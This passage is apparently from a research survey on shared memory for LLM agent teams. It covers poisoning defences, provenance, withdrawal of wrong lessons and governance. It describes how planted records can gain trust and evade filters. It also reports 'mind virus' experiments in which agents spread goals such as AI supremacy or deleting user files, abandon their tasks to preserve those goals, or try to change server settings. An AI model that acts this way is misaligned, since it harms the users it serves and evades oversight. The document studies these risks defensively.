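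The limit is strictest for promotion. A score of 0.48 blocks retrieval, but 0.34 is enough to block promotion. An agent can therefore keep and use a record with a score of 0.40 in its own store if no other rule catches it. If someone tries to promote it, MAPLE-Guard deactivates the record.

The writer's reputation counts for only 2 percent of the score, so a trusted contributor that turns malicious gains little from it. But each record has its own trust value, which rises by 0.03 when an agent uses the record in a successful task, whether or not the record helped, and falls by 0.05 when the task fails. A planted record that does no harm at first could therefore build up trust. By these updates alone, it would take eight failed tasks to lower its trust value from the maximum of 1 to below the 0.62 that promotion requires.

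Xiong and colleagues tested teams of eight agents, three of them controlled by the attacker. One comparison used tasks from AppWorld and the model Gemma 4 31B. Damage here means the share of the honest agents' final answers in which the agent had retrieved a poisoned record and got the task wrong:

| Version | Tasks completed correctly | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| All four checks | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Check at retrieval only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
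| All four checks, without feedback from the correct answers | 67.7% | 16.3% |

Checking only what agents retrieve was much less effective than checking every step. In a separate test on questions about long conversation histories, removing the promotion check, which is made when a record moves to a store with more readers, did more harm than removing any other check. The share of correct tasks fell from 73.6 to 60.0 percent, and damage rose from 0.9 to 14.5 percent. This is good evidence for checking a record again at promotion, even if it passed a check when an agent first wrote it.

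A serious limitation of the full system is that it adjusts its trust in each record after comparing the agents' work with known correct answers, which a company rarely has. Without those answers, the four checks did little better than the retrieval filter did with them, as the last row of the table shows. MAPLE-Guard also relies on accurate provenance, and in most of the tests the attacker did not know about the guard.

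It was much less effective in larger groups. With 30 agents, damage fell only from 26.5 to 23.2 percent, and with 50 agents from 24.3 to 21.8 percent. These groups also had more attackers and communicated in a different pattern, so size may not be the only reason. Even so, the results give a company with 200 agents little reason to expect the near-zero damage seen in the smaller test.

An ordinary filter sometimes worked better than MAPLE-Guard. In a test of attacks through tools, agents got 60.5 percent of tasks right when the researchers screened retrieved records with PIGuard, a trained detector of prompt injection, compared with 33.3 percent with MAPLE-Guard. In the two settings where the researchers used both, agents completed more tasks than with either alone. Without any attack, adding MAPLE-Guard changed task success by between −1.5 and +7 points, so the checks seem to do little harm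 to ordinary work.

### Keeping candidates apart from trusted records

MAPLE-Guard has to estimate how suspicious a piece of text is. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) proposes a design that depends less on such judgements. Agents can write freely to a store of candidate records, but no agent loads that store automatically. Agents do load a second store, which holds trusted records. A model can propose moving a candidate into the trusted store, but only the software around the model can approve the move.

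The software approves a candidate record that meets five conditions: it fits a fixed form, comes from a permitted source, has a permitted access level, carries no more authority than the rules allow, and expires within a set time. Free-form instructions, commands and changes to permissions do not fit the form, so the software rejects them. When an agent later loads the record, it receives only certain fields and never the original text.

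The timeout lesson would fit such a form, with "reporting" as the database, "timeout" as the setting, "30 seconds" as the value and "30 June" as the expiry. An attacker would have no room to add an instruction. The form would also have helped with the honest mistake, since the checkout agent would have seen which database the lesson was about. But a permitted contributor that turned malicious could enter 3,000 seconds instead of 30, and the record would still meet all five conditions, so someone still has to test whether the value is right.

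Agents also have to read material that has not passed through the trusted store, such as web pages and emails. After an agent reads this material, the software lets it summarise and analyse but blocks risky actions, such as running commands, messaging other agents or writing to trusted memory. The restriction lasts until the agent starts with a fresh context or an outside check clears the material.

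Zha and Wang prove that under these rules an attacker's text cannot complete the sequence of entering a file, returning to an agent's context and causing a risky action. The proof assumes that the software controls every relevant read and action and never loses track of which files are untrusted. In tests on one agent framework, the design blocked every attack they had demonstrated, and the agents could still do their normal work. They have not yet published how much it slows agents down.

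The main drawback is that the trusted store limits what agents can share. Facts and settings fit into its fields, but it would reject many workflows because they consist of commands and free-form advice. A company could use the strict form for facts and send workflows to a human reviewer, although the kind of lesson that affects behaviour most directly would then take extra work to share.

### Goals that make agents spread them

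A planted record has no effect until an agent finds it, but agents can also actively spread ideas to each other. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on. They tested both harmless causes, such as protecting whales, and harmful ones, such as AI dominance over people.

In the first experiment, six coding agents shared a list of programming tasks. One agent began with instructions to promote a cause and could only send messages. The other five could write code, message each other and keep notes in memory files. Each agent had 30 turns. The researchers had a language model rewrite the instructions over several generations and kept the versions that spread best.

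The researchers judged infection from the agents' memory files, because conversations and follow-up questions gave unreliable results. Each agent was told that its context was about to disappear and had a last chance to write down what mattered to it. A model then scored the file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if it scored 3, meaning that its notes clearly promoted the cause and didn't merely show that it had discussed whales.

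The harmless causes spread in nearly every model. The AI supremacy goal spread in teams using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in teams using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some of the infected Gemini agents stopped their assigned work and wrote files to preserve the goal. More dangerous behaviour was rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent tried to change settings on the cloud server.

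The team's layout also affected how far the goal spread. In the first layout, the infected agent could message all five others. In the second, it could message only one agent, which could message the rest. Far fewer agents became infected in the second layout because the goal usually failed to pass from that intermediate agent to the others. Much of the spread in the first layout had therefore come directly from one persistent agent, with little need for the agents it infected to pass the goal on.

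### Chains of agents with no memory of the conversation

A goal can spread through a large organisation only if it persists after the conversation ends. In the second experiment, agents met in pairs and had ten turns each. The researchers then wiped the agents' contexts, so each agent kept only what it had written in its files. Infected agents went on to meet new agents, for up to ten meetings in a row.

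The researchers also tested four goals that required a particular action, from leaving an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files. All four spread with both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, even though Haiku had resisted every harmful ideology. The successful versions presented the action as helpful. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the AI supremacy goal, was about as easy to infect as Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. Harmful goals generally spread less well than harmless ones, but a model that resisted one kind of goal did not always resist another.

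If an infected agent converts each agent it meets with probability $p$, the number of infected agents grows when each one meets more than $1/p$ others. The value of $p$ depended heavily on where the infected agent had saved the goal. One of the files each agent could edit was added to its instructions at the start of every session. Agents that had saved the goal there infected 55 percent of the agents they met, so two meetings each would be enough for growth. Agents that had saved it in any other file usually overlooked or ignored it. They infected 17 percent, so they would need six meetings each.

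In MemoryDojo, content in Letta's core memory, which the system loaded every time, had a lasting influence. A company can reduce this risk by preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions and by never loading shared lessons as instructions.

The ideologies often changed as agents retold them. One message began as an argument for AI rights and ended as a custom of treating other agents with respect. Agents kept passing it on even after the original demand had disappeared. Some versions led agents to copy the text word for word, which prevented this kind of change.

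### A short warning

The researchers then added one paragraph to the agents' instructions, warning them about self-spreading patterns of thought. The warning reduced infection to almost nothing, and it still worked when the researchers evolved new versions of the goals to overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the goal from its own file.

Agents with a task were also harder to infect than idle ones, mainly because the work distracted infected agents from passing the goal on. When the researchers built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, their usual method failed to produce a goal that spread. Records from the real Moltbook contained several attempts to spread a goal, but the researchers found no sign that any had been very successful.

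A warning takes almost no effort to add, so it makes sense to use one wherever agents share memory. It would probably do little against ordinary planted content, such as a false timeout, which contains no request to spread it. A company should also check that warned agents still accept legitimate requests to pass on a lesson, such as a notice that a database is down.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. Making one takes considerable effort, and it may not work on another model. An attacker often has easier options too, since taking over a single agent is enough when all the agents run on one machine. The researchers expect the risk to grow as companies use more specialised agents, because an attacker might then have to pass through several agents to reach one with special permissions. A mind virus could also be hard to remove, since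 any agent that still carried the goal could infect the others again.

Their experiments may overstate the danger because the agents had little other work or history and could talk for longer than many real agents do. They may also understate it, because the researchers optimised the goals mainly for two models, and a more skilled attacker might find better ones. The agents spread the goals through messages and kept them in their own files, so the study did not test a shared store where one infected record could reach every agent without a conversation.

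### Could misaligned goals spread without an attacker?

In those experiments, the researchers supplied the goal. Some AI safety researchers worry that one copy of a model could develop a misaligned goal, one that its developers and users do not want, and pass it to other copies. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Redwood Research, 2025), Alex Mallen describes how an AI that behaves well when first deployed could become consistently misaligned as its long-term memories change.

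*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread*, a 2026 post, argues that a dangerous goal could spread between copies of a model after release. A model might adopt such a goal only in rare situations, such as an unusually ambitious real-world task, so tests before release could miss it. An agent with a long-term goal would have a reason to recruit other copies, because more agents could do more of the work, and it could reach them through shared code, memory files and other common text. It would not need to deceive its developers throughout training, so the problem could appear in models that are not capable of such deception.

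The post's main example is a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. That case involved public posts rather than a memory store. According to the post, a deliberate, consistent version of such spread was quite unlikely with the models of the time, but was still the most plausible way for an AI to become consistently hostile in the near future.

A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that training favours some tendencies over others more strongly than deployment does, so if training has not produced a model that seeks power, selection among text memories probably won't either. The commenter accepts that this argument is less convincing if a developer works hard to prevent scheming during training and does nothing about it afterwards. Another comment argues that memories which spread quickly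 would crowd out those that serve a long-term plan.

The results on mind viruses partly support these replies. Harmful goals spread less well, and agents often made a message milder as they passed it on. But the chains were short, and agents that copied the text exactly could preserve a harmful goal. The replies also concern goals that arise by chance, so they are less reassuring about an agent that deliberately writes for its successors.

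Anthropic gave a different answer in its risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, arguing that the model was not good enough at planning and acting in secret to spread a goal unnoticed. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread* says this is true for now but will probably stop being true soon. A lack of past incidents would not rule out future ones, because each new model is more capable than the last and a misaligned agent might make no attempt until it had a good chance of success. The post therefore recommends that companies assess whether a model's goals stay stable throughout its deployment, as well as what they are at the start.

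Researchers have begun to test parts of the argument. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals*, by a research fellow working with staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests of whether a model that takes over work containing misaligned actions continues, corrects or ignores them. In early results, leading models sometimes continued the misaligned actions. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether an agent that cannot achieve a misaligned goal in its own session can use memory to get a later, well-behaved agent to pursue it.

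The fellow's post also describes two incidents during tests of AI agents' hacking skills. In one, a misaligned goal survived several rounds of summarising as an agent's context filled up. In the other, OpenAI's agents used shared online repositories to pass hacking methods between separate runs. These incidents show that written records can carry plans from one context to another. They are weaker evidence that a record can make a well-behaved agent misbehave, because the agents were already working on similar tasks and may have had the same reasons to cheat.

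One reason for hope, according to the post, is that goals that spread this way have to pass through text that people can inspect, unlike goals hidden in a model's weights. A shared memory store is one of the easier places to look. But watching every channel is expensive and can conflict with privacy, and agents may have other ways to pass goals on. In experiments that Lin and colleagues describe, some agents with misaligned goals passed them on through shared files after the researchers disabled the memory tool.

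## How can a shared lesson be traced, corrected and withdrawn?

Deleting a wrong lesson from a shared store is only part of the repair, because other agents may already have put it in a summary, copied it into a workflow or changed a setting because of it. Software can find the records that depend on it in milliseconds if every agent noted its sources as it wrote, but a copy made without noting the source has no link to the original.

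### What a provenance record has to hold

To trace a lesson, an engineer needs to know who wrote it, from what, who approved it and what agents later built on it. For the organisational copy of the timeout lesson, the record could look like this:

| Question | What to store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The agent, its user or team, and the time | An agent on the reporting team, 10 March |
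| From what? | The parent records, the versions the writer read, and the original evidence | Version 1 of the team lesson, which came from the note about one failed report on 3 March |
| Who approved it? | The reviewer, the time, and the exact text the reviewer saw | A database engineer, 12 March |
| What did agents build on it? | Later records, settings and other actions that used it | A database guide, a checkout workflow and the payment page's time limit |

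Some lists of what to record about a lesson also include its scope. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on work at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in the United States. For each update to a stored workflow, it recommends recording the name of the scientist behind it, the instrument, the supporting evidence, the conditions under which it applies and its review status. It also warns against accepting an agent's memory of an approval in place of the approval itself. The reviewer's name should therefore come from the review system, as it does in cq, rather than from text an agent can write.

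The writer can answer the first three questions soon after creating the record, but nobody can answer the fourth until later records exist. Each new record lists its parent records, and software follows those links in reverse to find what agents built on a lesson. The result is only as complete as those lists.

### Withdrawing the timeout lesson

Suppose the timeout lesson reaches the checkout team by a longer route than before. In April, a model writes a database guide for the whole company, using the organisational lesson and several others. An agent on the checkout team copies the guide's advice into the team's payment workflow. In May, the team works out why customers are waiting on frozen pages, and an engineer withdraws the organisational lesson. The store then holds these records:

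| Record | Source | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Note: the report failed at 5 seconds on 3 March and worked at 30 | The reporting agent's test | Keep it as a true account of that night |
| Team lesson: our Postgres needs 30 seconds | The note | Keep it, but add the team's name |
| Organisational lesson: our Postgres needs 30 seconds | The team lesson | Withdraw it |
| Guide, first sentence: set all Postgres timeouts to 30 seconds | The organisational lesson | Withdraw the sentence |
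| Guide, second sentence: close the connection after each job | An unrelated lesson | Keep it |
| Checkout workflow, step 4: set the payment timeout to 30 seconds | The guide's first sentence | Withdraw the step |
| Warehouse lesson: stock queries need 30 seconds | Either the organisational lesson or the warehouse agent's own test | Keep it, because the test is enough |
| Payroll note: wait 30 seconds for Postgres | The guide, but the agent did not record this | Withdraw it, but the software will miss it |

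Withdrawing the organisational lesson also withdraws the records derived from it, but not the records it was derived from. The team lesson is still correct for the reporting team until the June upgrade. The checkout workflow now lacks a step, and someone has to fill in the correct value of 5 seconds because withdrawing a lesson doesn't replace it.

No link leads to the payroll note, so it stays in the store, along with anything agents later write based on it. The note has no recorded parent, so it looks like a first-hand observation, and an agent that finds it could propose the same lesson to the organisation again.

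Complete provenance would not have prevented the original mistake. It would have correctly shown that an agent ran a real test and an engineer approved the result. Provenance shows where a lesson came from, but someone still has to judge whether the lesson is right and where it applies.

### Truth maintenance systems

The method in this example is much older than language-model agents. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for each of its beliefs, which he called justifications. A justification may need several other beliefs to hold at once, and a belief may have several alternative justifications. The program marks a belief "in" while at least one of its justifications holds and "out" when none does. When a belief goes out, the program re-examines every belief that depended on it.

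*Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026) adapts Doyle's method to an organisation's shared store. When a claim changes, the software collects every claim that depends on it, directly or through other claims. It checks each one once, after the claims that support it, and finally rechecks any claims that conflict with one whose status has changed.

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) found that systems like Doyle's had trouble with several contradictory assumptions at once. One of de Kleer's earlier programs looked for faults in electronic circuits. It assumed that every component worked, predicted the measurements, and used any contradiction to narrow down which component had failed. To handle contradictory assumptions, de Kleer labelled each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. A program can then check the label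 to see whether a failed assumption affects the conclusion, without repeating the reasoning.

If $L(r)$ is the label of record $r$ and $D$ is the set of things that have turned out to be wrong, the rule is

$$L(r) = \{S_1, \dots, S_m\}, \qquad r \text{ survives if } S_i \cap D = \varnothing \text{ for at least one } i$$

Each set $S_i$ is sufficient support by itself, so the record survives as long as one set contains nothing from $D$. In the timeout example, let $m$ be the reporting agent's test in March, $w$ the warehouse agent's test, and $g$ the assumption that the company's other databases are as slow as the reporting team's:

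| Record | Label | After $g$ fails |
|---|---|---|
| Team lesson | $\{m\}$ | Survives |
| Organisational lesson | $\{m, g\}$ | Falls |
| Guide's first sentence | $\{m, g\}$ | Falls |
| Checkout step | $\{m, g\}$ | Falls |
| Warehouse lesson | $\{m, g\}$ or $\{w\}$ | Survives |

The March test was sound, but $g$ was wrong, and nobody had written it down. Without $g$ in the labels, an engineer who tried to withdraw the lesson by rejecting its evidence would have to reject $m$, which would also withdraw the team lesson. Stating a lesson's scope when promoting it therefore makes it easier to withdraw later, because the scope is often what turns out to be wrong.

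### Can a model name its own sources?

Truth maintenance works only if the recorded reasons are correct. A program that draws conclusions by fixed rules can record its reasons exactly, but a language model that writes a summary has to report which sources it used. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) tested how reliable such reports are. A model read summaries of 300 cancer research papers, 61 of which had since been retracted. It extracted facts, decided which names referred to the same thing and wrote summaries of related topics. Together with links that software added by fixed rules, this produced a store of 24,381 items.

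Existing systems usually delete only the facts that came directly from a withdrawn source. In this store, doing so reduced the share of searches that returned at least one item without valid support only from 32.2 to 28.0 percent, because most of the damage was in the summaries and in links that the software had derived.

Rebuilding the store without the retracted papers would remove their content, but it would also change many other items. Two builds from the same 300 papers differed in 29,475 items because the model made different choices each time. Leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248 items. Comparing the stores before and after a rebuild therefore wouldn't show which changes were due to the retractions.

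Choudhary therefore had the model list the sources for each item when creating it, including alternatives that would each be enough to support the item. The software could then process a withdrawal in 1 to 21 milliseconds. To check the lists, Choudhary removed the withdrawn evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion.

The lists were right 68 percent of the time in one test and 85 percent in another for decisions that two names meant the same thing. They were right only about a third of the time for summaries, and every error kept a summary that should have been removed. The model had listed the facts behind each sentence, but the software treated each of those facts as enough to support the whole summary. A summary could therefore be kept when only one of its sentences still had evidence.

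When the model listed sources for each sentence, the lists were correct for 100 percent of the affected sentences in the first test and 88 percent in the second. The software could then keep 33 of 35 affected summaries and delete only the sentences that had lost their support. There were few summaries, and the test measured what the model would still write, which may include information from its training. But the fix is easy enough to copy. The company's database guide should record a source for each sentence, as in the example, rather than one list for the whole document.

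### MemClaw and the rejected corrections

Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service for groups of agents, while customers could use it. Three of the five researchers work for Caura.ai, the company behind the service, and they point out that an independent test would carry more weight. They looked for four kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised leakage | A support agent reads billing notes meant for finance | Agents could fetch other groups' records by identifier until the company fixed this |
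| Stale propagation | One agent updates a customer's address, but another keeps using the old one | Agents in the same group found new records in 117 of 120 cases |
| Contradiction persistence | Two incompatible preferences both stay active | The service resolved all 90 contradictions that got into the store, but it rejected many corrections first |
| Provenance collapse | Nobody can tell who recorded a fact or where it came from | The service preserved all 50 chains of records |

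For the provenance test, a program wrote 50 chains of four records: an observation, a hypothesis, a fix and a check that the fix had worked. Each record after the first included a link to its parent. The program then followed the links back from the last record in each chain. It recovered every chain, with the right writer at each step, typically in about 1.2 seconds per chain. In earlier runs, some chains had broken because the program exceeded the service's limit of ten records per second and the service refused the excess. The result shows that MemClaw keeps the links it receives, but not that agents would supply them, since the test program identified every parent correctly.

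The access gap affects tracing because provenance links contain record identifiers. When an agent requested a record by its identifier, MemClaw had the agent's identity but checked only whether the agent and the record belonged to the same company. An agent without permission to read another group's records could therefore open one by following a link to it. Caura.ai fixed this the day after the test. In a new test, all 36 forbidden attempts failed and all 36 permitted ones succeeded. The new test did not cover search. In the first round, 72 of 164 searches for one group's records also returned another group's, although the key used for those searches gave access to the whole company.

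The most instructive failure involved corrections. Suppose the store holds the record "The checkout database timeout is 30 seconds", and an agent tries to correct it:

1. The agent submits "The checkout database timeout is 5 seconds".
2. Before saving it, MemClaw's duplicate filter compares it with existing records. The two sentences differ by one number, so the filter treats the correction as a duplicate and rejects it.
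3. MemClaw's contradiction detector runs only after a record enters the store. It would have noticed that the two records give different values for the same setting, and would have marked the older one as outdated.
4. The correction never enters the store, so the detector never sees it. The old record stays active, and the agent receives an error that suggests the store already has this information.

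The clearest corrections are the most likely to fail in this way, because they repeat the original sentence and change only what was wrong. In the test, MemClaw rejected 206 of 400 records. Many of the rejected records were exact duplicates, partly because the test program used a limited range of wording, so the figure does not estimate how often real corrections would fail. When MemClaw accepted both records in a contradictory pair, the detector marked the older one as outdated every time, within about six seconds.

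Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions before duplicates, or loosening the duplicate filter when a record states its subject, property and value in separate fields. Other systems could also mistake a correction for a duplicate. SAP's software, for instance, can reject a new memory as a repeat of an old one, so it is worth testing whether it accepts a one-word correction.

### Committing and revoking lessons with MemTX

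Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, borrow a different idea from databases, the transaction. A transaction is a group of changes that other users cannot see until the database has checked and committed them. In MemTX, an agent first writes a lesson as a draft and declares which records it came from. Other agents normally cannot see the draft. When the agent asks to commit it, the software makes four checks:

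- The writer must be at least 60 percent confident, or the source must have high authority.
- The lesson must be valid at the current time.
- It must not conflict with a newer or more authoritative record. If two sources of equal authority disagree, the software sets the new lesson aside for a person to decide. It also blocks lessons that come from a revoked record, and shared lessons that come from a private one.
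- None of the earlier records behind the lesson may be awaiting revocation.

If a committed lesson later proves wrong, an agent can revoke it. The software then follows the declared links from that lesson to everything derived from it. It revokes the derived beliefs and sets aside the derived summaries and copies until someone rebuilds them from sources that are still valid. Li and colleagues checked 5.5 million possible states of a small version of the system and found none in which an active record depended on a revoked one.

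That guarantee is stricter than truth maintenance. MemTX would revoke the warehouse lesson because the organisational lesson was one of its parents, even though the warehouse agent's own test was enough to support it. The agent would then have to write the lesson again. For a refund or a payment setting, revoking too much is safer than revoking too little, but in a large store it could remove a lot of sound knowledge.

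Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight other systems on 90 cases. Sixty contained a trap, such as a false tool result or an outdated record that arrived after a correction. The other 30 were ordinary tasks, so a system that blocked everything would score badly. Another 56 cases combined several problems at once. The table gives the share of cases that each system handled correctly:

| Model | MemTX, main cases | Best other system | MemTX, harder cases | Best other system |
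|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

Without the step that follows links from a revoked lesson, MemTX handled about 11 percent fewer of the main cases. In a separate set of 24 refund tasks, agents using MemTX never took an irreversible action based on a wrong value, while agents using the other systems did so in 12.5 to 50 percent of tasks. The comparison favours MemTX somewhat, because Li and colleagues designed the cases around the failures it is meant to prevent and wrote their own versions of the competing systems.

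In the harder cases, an outdated lesson could also return after it had been corrected. MemTX rejects a record if someone committed a conflicting one after the writer started its transaction. But when an agent tried again in a new transaction, the correction was already there at the start, so this check no longer rejected the outdated record. MemTX then compared the authority of the two sources and could accept the outdated record. A store should therefore keep track of the values it has rejected as well as those it has accepted.

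### Copies without a recorded source

MemTX can follow only the links that agents declare. In one group of the harder cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every system failed all of these cases with every model. GPT-5.5 copied the information without naming the private record as its source, so MemTX had no link to check. MemTX would miss the payroll note in the timeout example for the same reason.

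The harness could record sources without relying on the agent, by logging every record in the agent's context when the agent writes a lesson. This would catch the payroll note, but it would also produce many false links. If an agent has ten records in context and uses only one, nine of the links are wrong, and withdrawing any of those nine records would needlessly cast doubt on the new lesson.

Software can treat unverified links between records as weaker evidence. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) proposes distinguishing verified support from loose associations and from cases where nobody knows what a record depends on. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that makes a broad list of records that a new observation might affect, then checks each one against the original observations. For example, a later conversation about train travel does not invalidate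 a travel plan, but a confirmed change of destination may invalidate a recommendation for the old destination.

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), a model instead reads the conversation and extracts the reasons for each memory, but it sees only part of the store and can miss a reason that lies elsewhere. Any such method relies on a model to judge what depends on what, and *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) acknowledges that wrong judgements lead to both missed and unnecessary revisions. For a lesson that many agents can read, a sensible compromise is to withdraw records with declared links automatically and send those with only suspected links to a reviewer.

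### Replacing, rolling back and deleting

A lesson that has gone out of date needs different treatment from one that was never right. Suppose a reporting team learns to use a 30-second timeout, and an upgrade in June makes that setting out of date. The team should stop using it, but an engineer investigating an old failure may still need to know what the setting was in April. Replacing the lesson therefore means marking it as superseded and linking it to the new one.

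Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a system that labels records as active, needs verification, historical only or superseded. In their example, an agent learns that a hotel has sold out. The system marks the old record of a free room as superseded, the claim that the hotel suits the user as needing verification, and the earlier decision to book it as historical only. A record about something similar stays active if it does not depend on the old one. A system that looked only for similar wording might withdraw it by mistake.

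Wang and colleagues tested the system on 300 questions, using links between records that they had supplied by hand. Without the step that updates dependent records, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11. The difference was too small to rule out chance, and the test does not show how well the system would work if it had to find the links itself.

Rolling back means returning the whole store to an earlier state. This is useful after a fault or an attack, when nobody knows which records changed. *MemTxn* (2026) reports that its software recovered every active record after simulated faults, without being told which ones the faults had altered. But if the company restored its store in May to its state before the timeout lesson arrived in March, it would also lose two months of good, unrelated lessons. The restored store could still contain older mistakes, since MemTxn does not check whether the records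 are true. *Always-On Agents* notes that coding agents already work with version control, which can restore earlier versions of a program, but their memory systems do not use it.

Deleting a record also removes its history, which may be necessary for a leaked password or a customer's personal details. According to *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, a deletion has to reach the original source, the records that came from it and any temporary copies that software keeps for speed. Engineers need the links between records to find all of these, so the links have to be kept until then. An engineer who deletes the original first may also delete the only list of the records that came from it.

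Correcting or withdrawing a shared lesson takes time, and agents may read the store before the change is complete. An agent could then find the corrected lesson next to an old summary that contradicts it. To prevent this, software can mark all the affected records as under review before it changes any of them. Agents that need those records can wait while the others continue working.

### Outdated rules that agents inherit

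A correction has little effect if it reaches the source but not the memory that agents read. In Nakayashiki's experiment, a newer record had withdrawn the warning against repeating a discount, but nobody had updated the memory. The memory still linked to its source, but agents that could look up only two of their six memories seldom checked that one.

What agents did depended almost entirely on whether they looked up that source. In the first run, agents that looked it up followed the current record in all 32 cases, while those that didn't look it up did so in only 2 of 118. The problem also occurred in a second scenario, which didn't involve discounts. A memory warned against a cheap supplier because of late deliveries, and agents followed the warning in 112 of 150 cases even though later delivery figures showed that it no longer applied.

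Showing the date of the latest source record next to each memory did not noticeably help. Three of the six memories had newer records, and a date could not show which change affected the agents' decision. The result also held for ten other models. They followed the current record in 92 of 250 cases when they chose what to look up, and in 247 of 250 when Nakayashiki made sure they saw the right source.

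The experiment shows the danger of leaving an agent to work out which memories to check when a source changes, though it does not show how often the problem occurs in real stores. A store that records which memories came from a source can mark them for review as soon as someone replaces that source. The agent then sees the warning about the discount with a label showing that its source has changed. This matters most for prohibitions, since an agent that obeys one never tries the forbidden action and so never finds out that the rule has lapsed.

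### Actions that agents have already taken

Revoking a lesson does not reverse what agents did because of it. MemTX includes agents' actions in its chain of links, so an engineer can find them. It marks reversible actions to be undone, but does not undo them. For irreversible actions, such as refunds or sent emails, it can only record that they happened.

MemTX therefore tries to prevent such actions by blocking any irreversible action while a relevant draft, including one of the agent's own, is waiting for a decision. In a test that replayed the 56 harder cases without a language model, MemTX still failed six. In four of those, a false tool result led to an irreversible action before any lesson had reached the commit checks. A stricter setting also requires the store to contain at least one fully checked lesson, but that lesson need not be related to the action.

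In the timeout example, withdrawing the lesson does not fix the services that already have a bad setting, and customers who gave up on a frozen payment page may not come back. Another agent can also relearn the lesson if it takes those settings as evidence. Engineers should therefore correct the settings when they correct the records, and keep a note in the store explaining why the old value was wrong.

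## Who should decide what an organisation's agents learn?

The people who know a subject should usually decide which lessons about it agents can rely on, while a central team runs the shared memory and controls access to it. This advice rests mostly on argument, because researchers have tested rules about who may read shared memory much more than rules about who should approve what goes into it. Human review can create a backlog that never clears, while automatic release can give every agent a wrong lesson before anyone notices.

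### Six decisions to assign

Access control settles who can read or write a record. As Cuadros and colleagues point out, it leaves open which candidates should become shared. An organisation therefore has at least six decisions to assign:

| Decision | Who could make it | In the timeout example |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Any agent or employee | The reporting agent |
| Approve | Someone who knows the work of the agents that will read the lesson | A database engineer for the reporting team, and a payments engineer before checkout agents can read it |
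| Edit | The lesson's owner, with a new approval if the meaning changes | The database engineer adds "reporting team" |
| Withdraw | Anyone affected can suspend it, and the owner decides whether to remove it | A checkout engineer suspends it in May |
| Read | Agents that need it and may see the material behind it | The reporting team's eight agents |
| Answer for it | Whoever approved it for that group of readers | The person who approved the organisational copy |

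Many systems combine these rights into a few roles. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system in which owners control everything in a shared workspace, stewards can edit it, and viewers can use it and add their own data without changing the original. With these roles, a checkout engineer who was only a viewer could see that the timeout lesson was wrong but could not stop other agents from reading it. It makes sense to let more people suspend a lesson than edit one, because the owner can quickly reverse a mistaken suspension.

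Editing deserves its own rule because it can produce a lesson that nobody has tested. Wilson gives the example of three companies that each nominate a lesson about payment providers sending the same message twice. A reviewer combines the three into one general lesson for the public store. The combined lesson may be more useful than the originals, but its wording goes beyond what any one company observed. Under Wilson's plan, each company keeps its original lesson whether the reviewer accepts, combines or rejects it. If the public version later goes out of date, the contributing companies get a notice and can check their own versions.

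Wilson also holds people and organisations, never agents, responsible for lessons. Under the proposed contributor agreement, contributors are not liable for what other people's agents do with a lesson, reviewers must check its quality, and nobody may review their own. Holding people responsible fits the timeout case well, because the harm began when someone shared the lesson with the whole company without stating where it applied. That person should answer for the result.

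### The case for a central owner

*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) argues for a single governance layer across all of a company's AI systems. In one example, a customer-support agent looks up a policy, recommends an action and opens a case. The policy may be out of date, the agent may be relying on a memory that another team wrote, and the logs may be too incomplete to reconstruct what happened. A central team can solve these problems once, instead of each department solving them separately for its own agents, and can also see when two departments have given agents contradictory rules.

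A central team is unlikely to know whether 30 seconds is the right timeout for a particular database. It would have to either ask the engineers who run the database, which adds a step, or approve whatever looks reasonable.

### The case for subject owners

*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, by researchers at SAP Signavio, divides approval by subject. In its purchasing example, procurement owns the rules for matching invoices to orders, finance owns payment policy, compliance owns legal constraints, and local managers own the exceptions for their subsidiaries. These exceptions are hard for an outsider to guess. For instance, a small price mismatch may be acceptable from a preferred supplier, but any mismatch on medical equipment needs a compliance review.

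*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* reports a test of agents on ten purchase requests, with four runs of each. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, agents followed company policy in 30 percent of runs without any company documents, 80 percent when they could search the documents, and 95 percent when they received separate rules that software had extracted from the documents. The paper traces most of the remaining errors to one rule whose stated scope was too broad, so agents refused purchases that the policy allowed. A purchasing expert might have noticed this, but the experiment did not test expert review.

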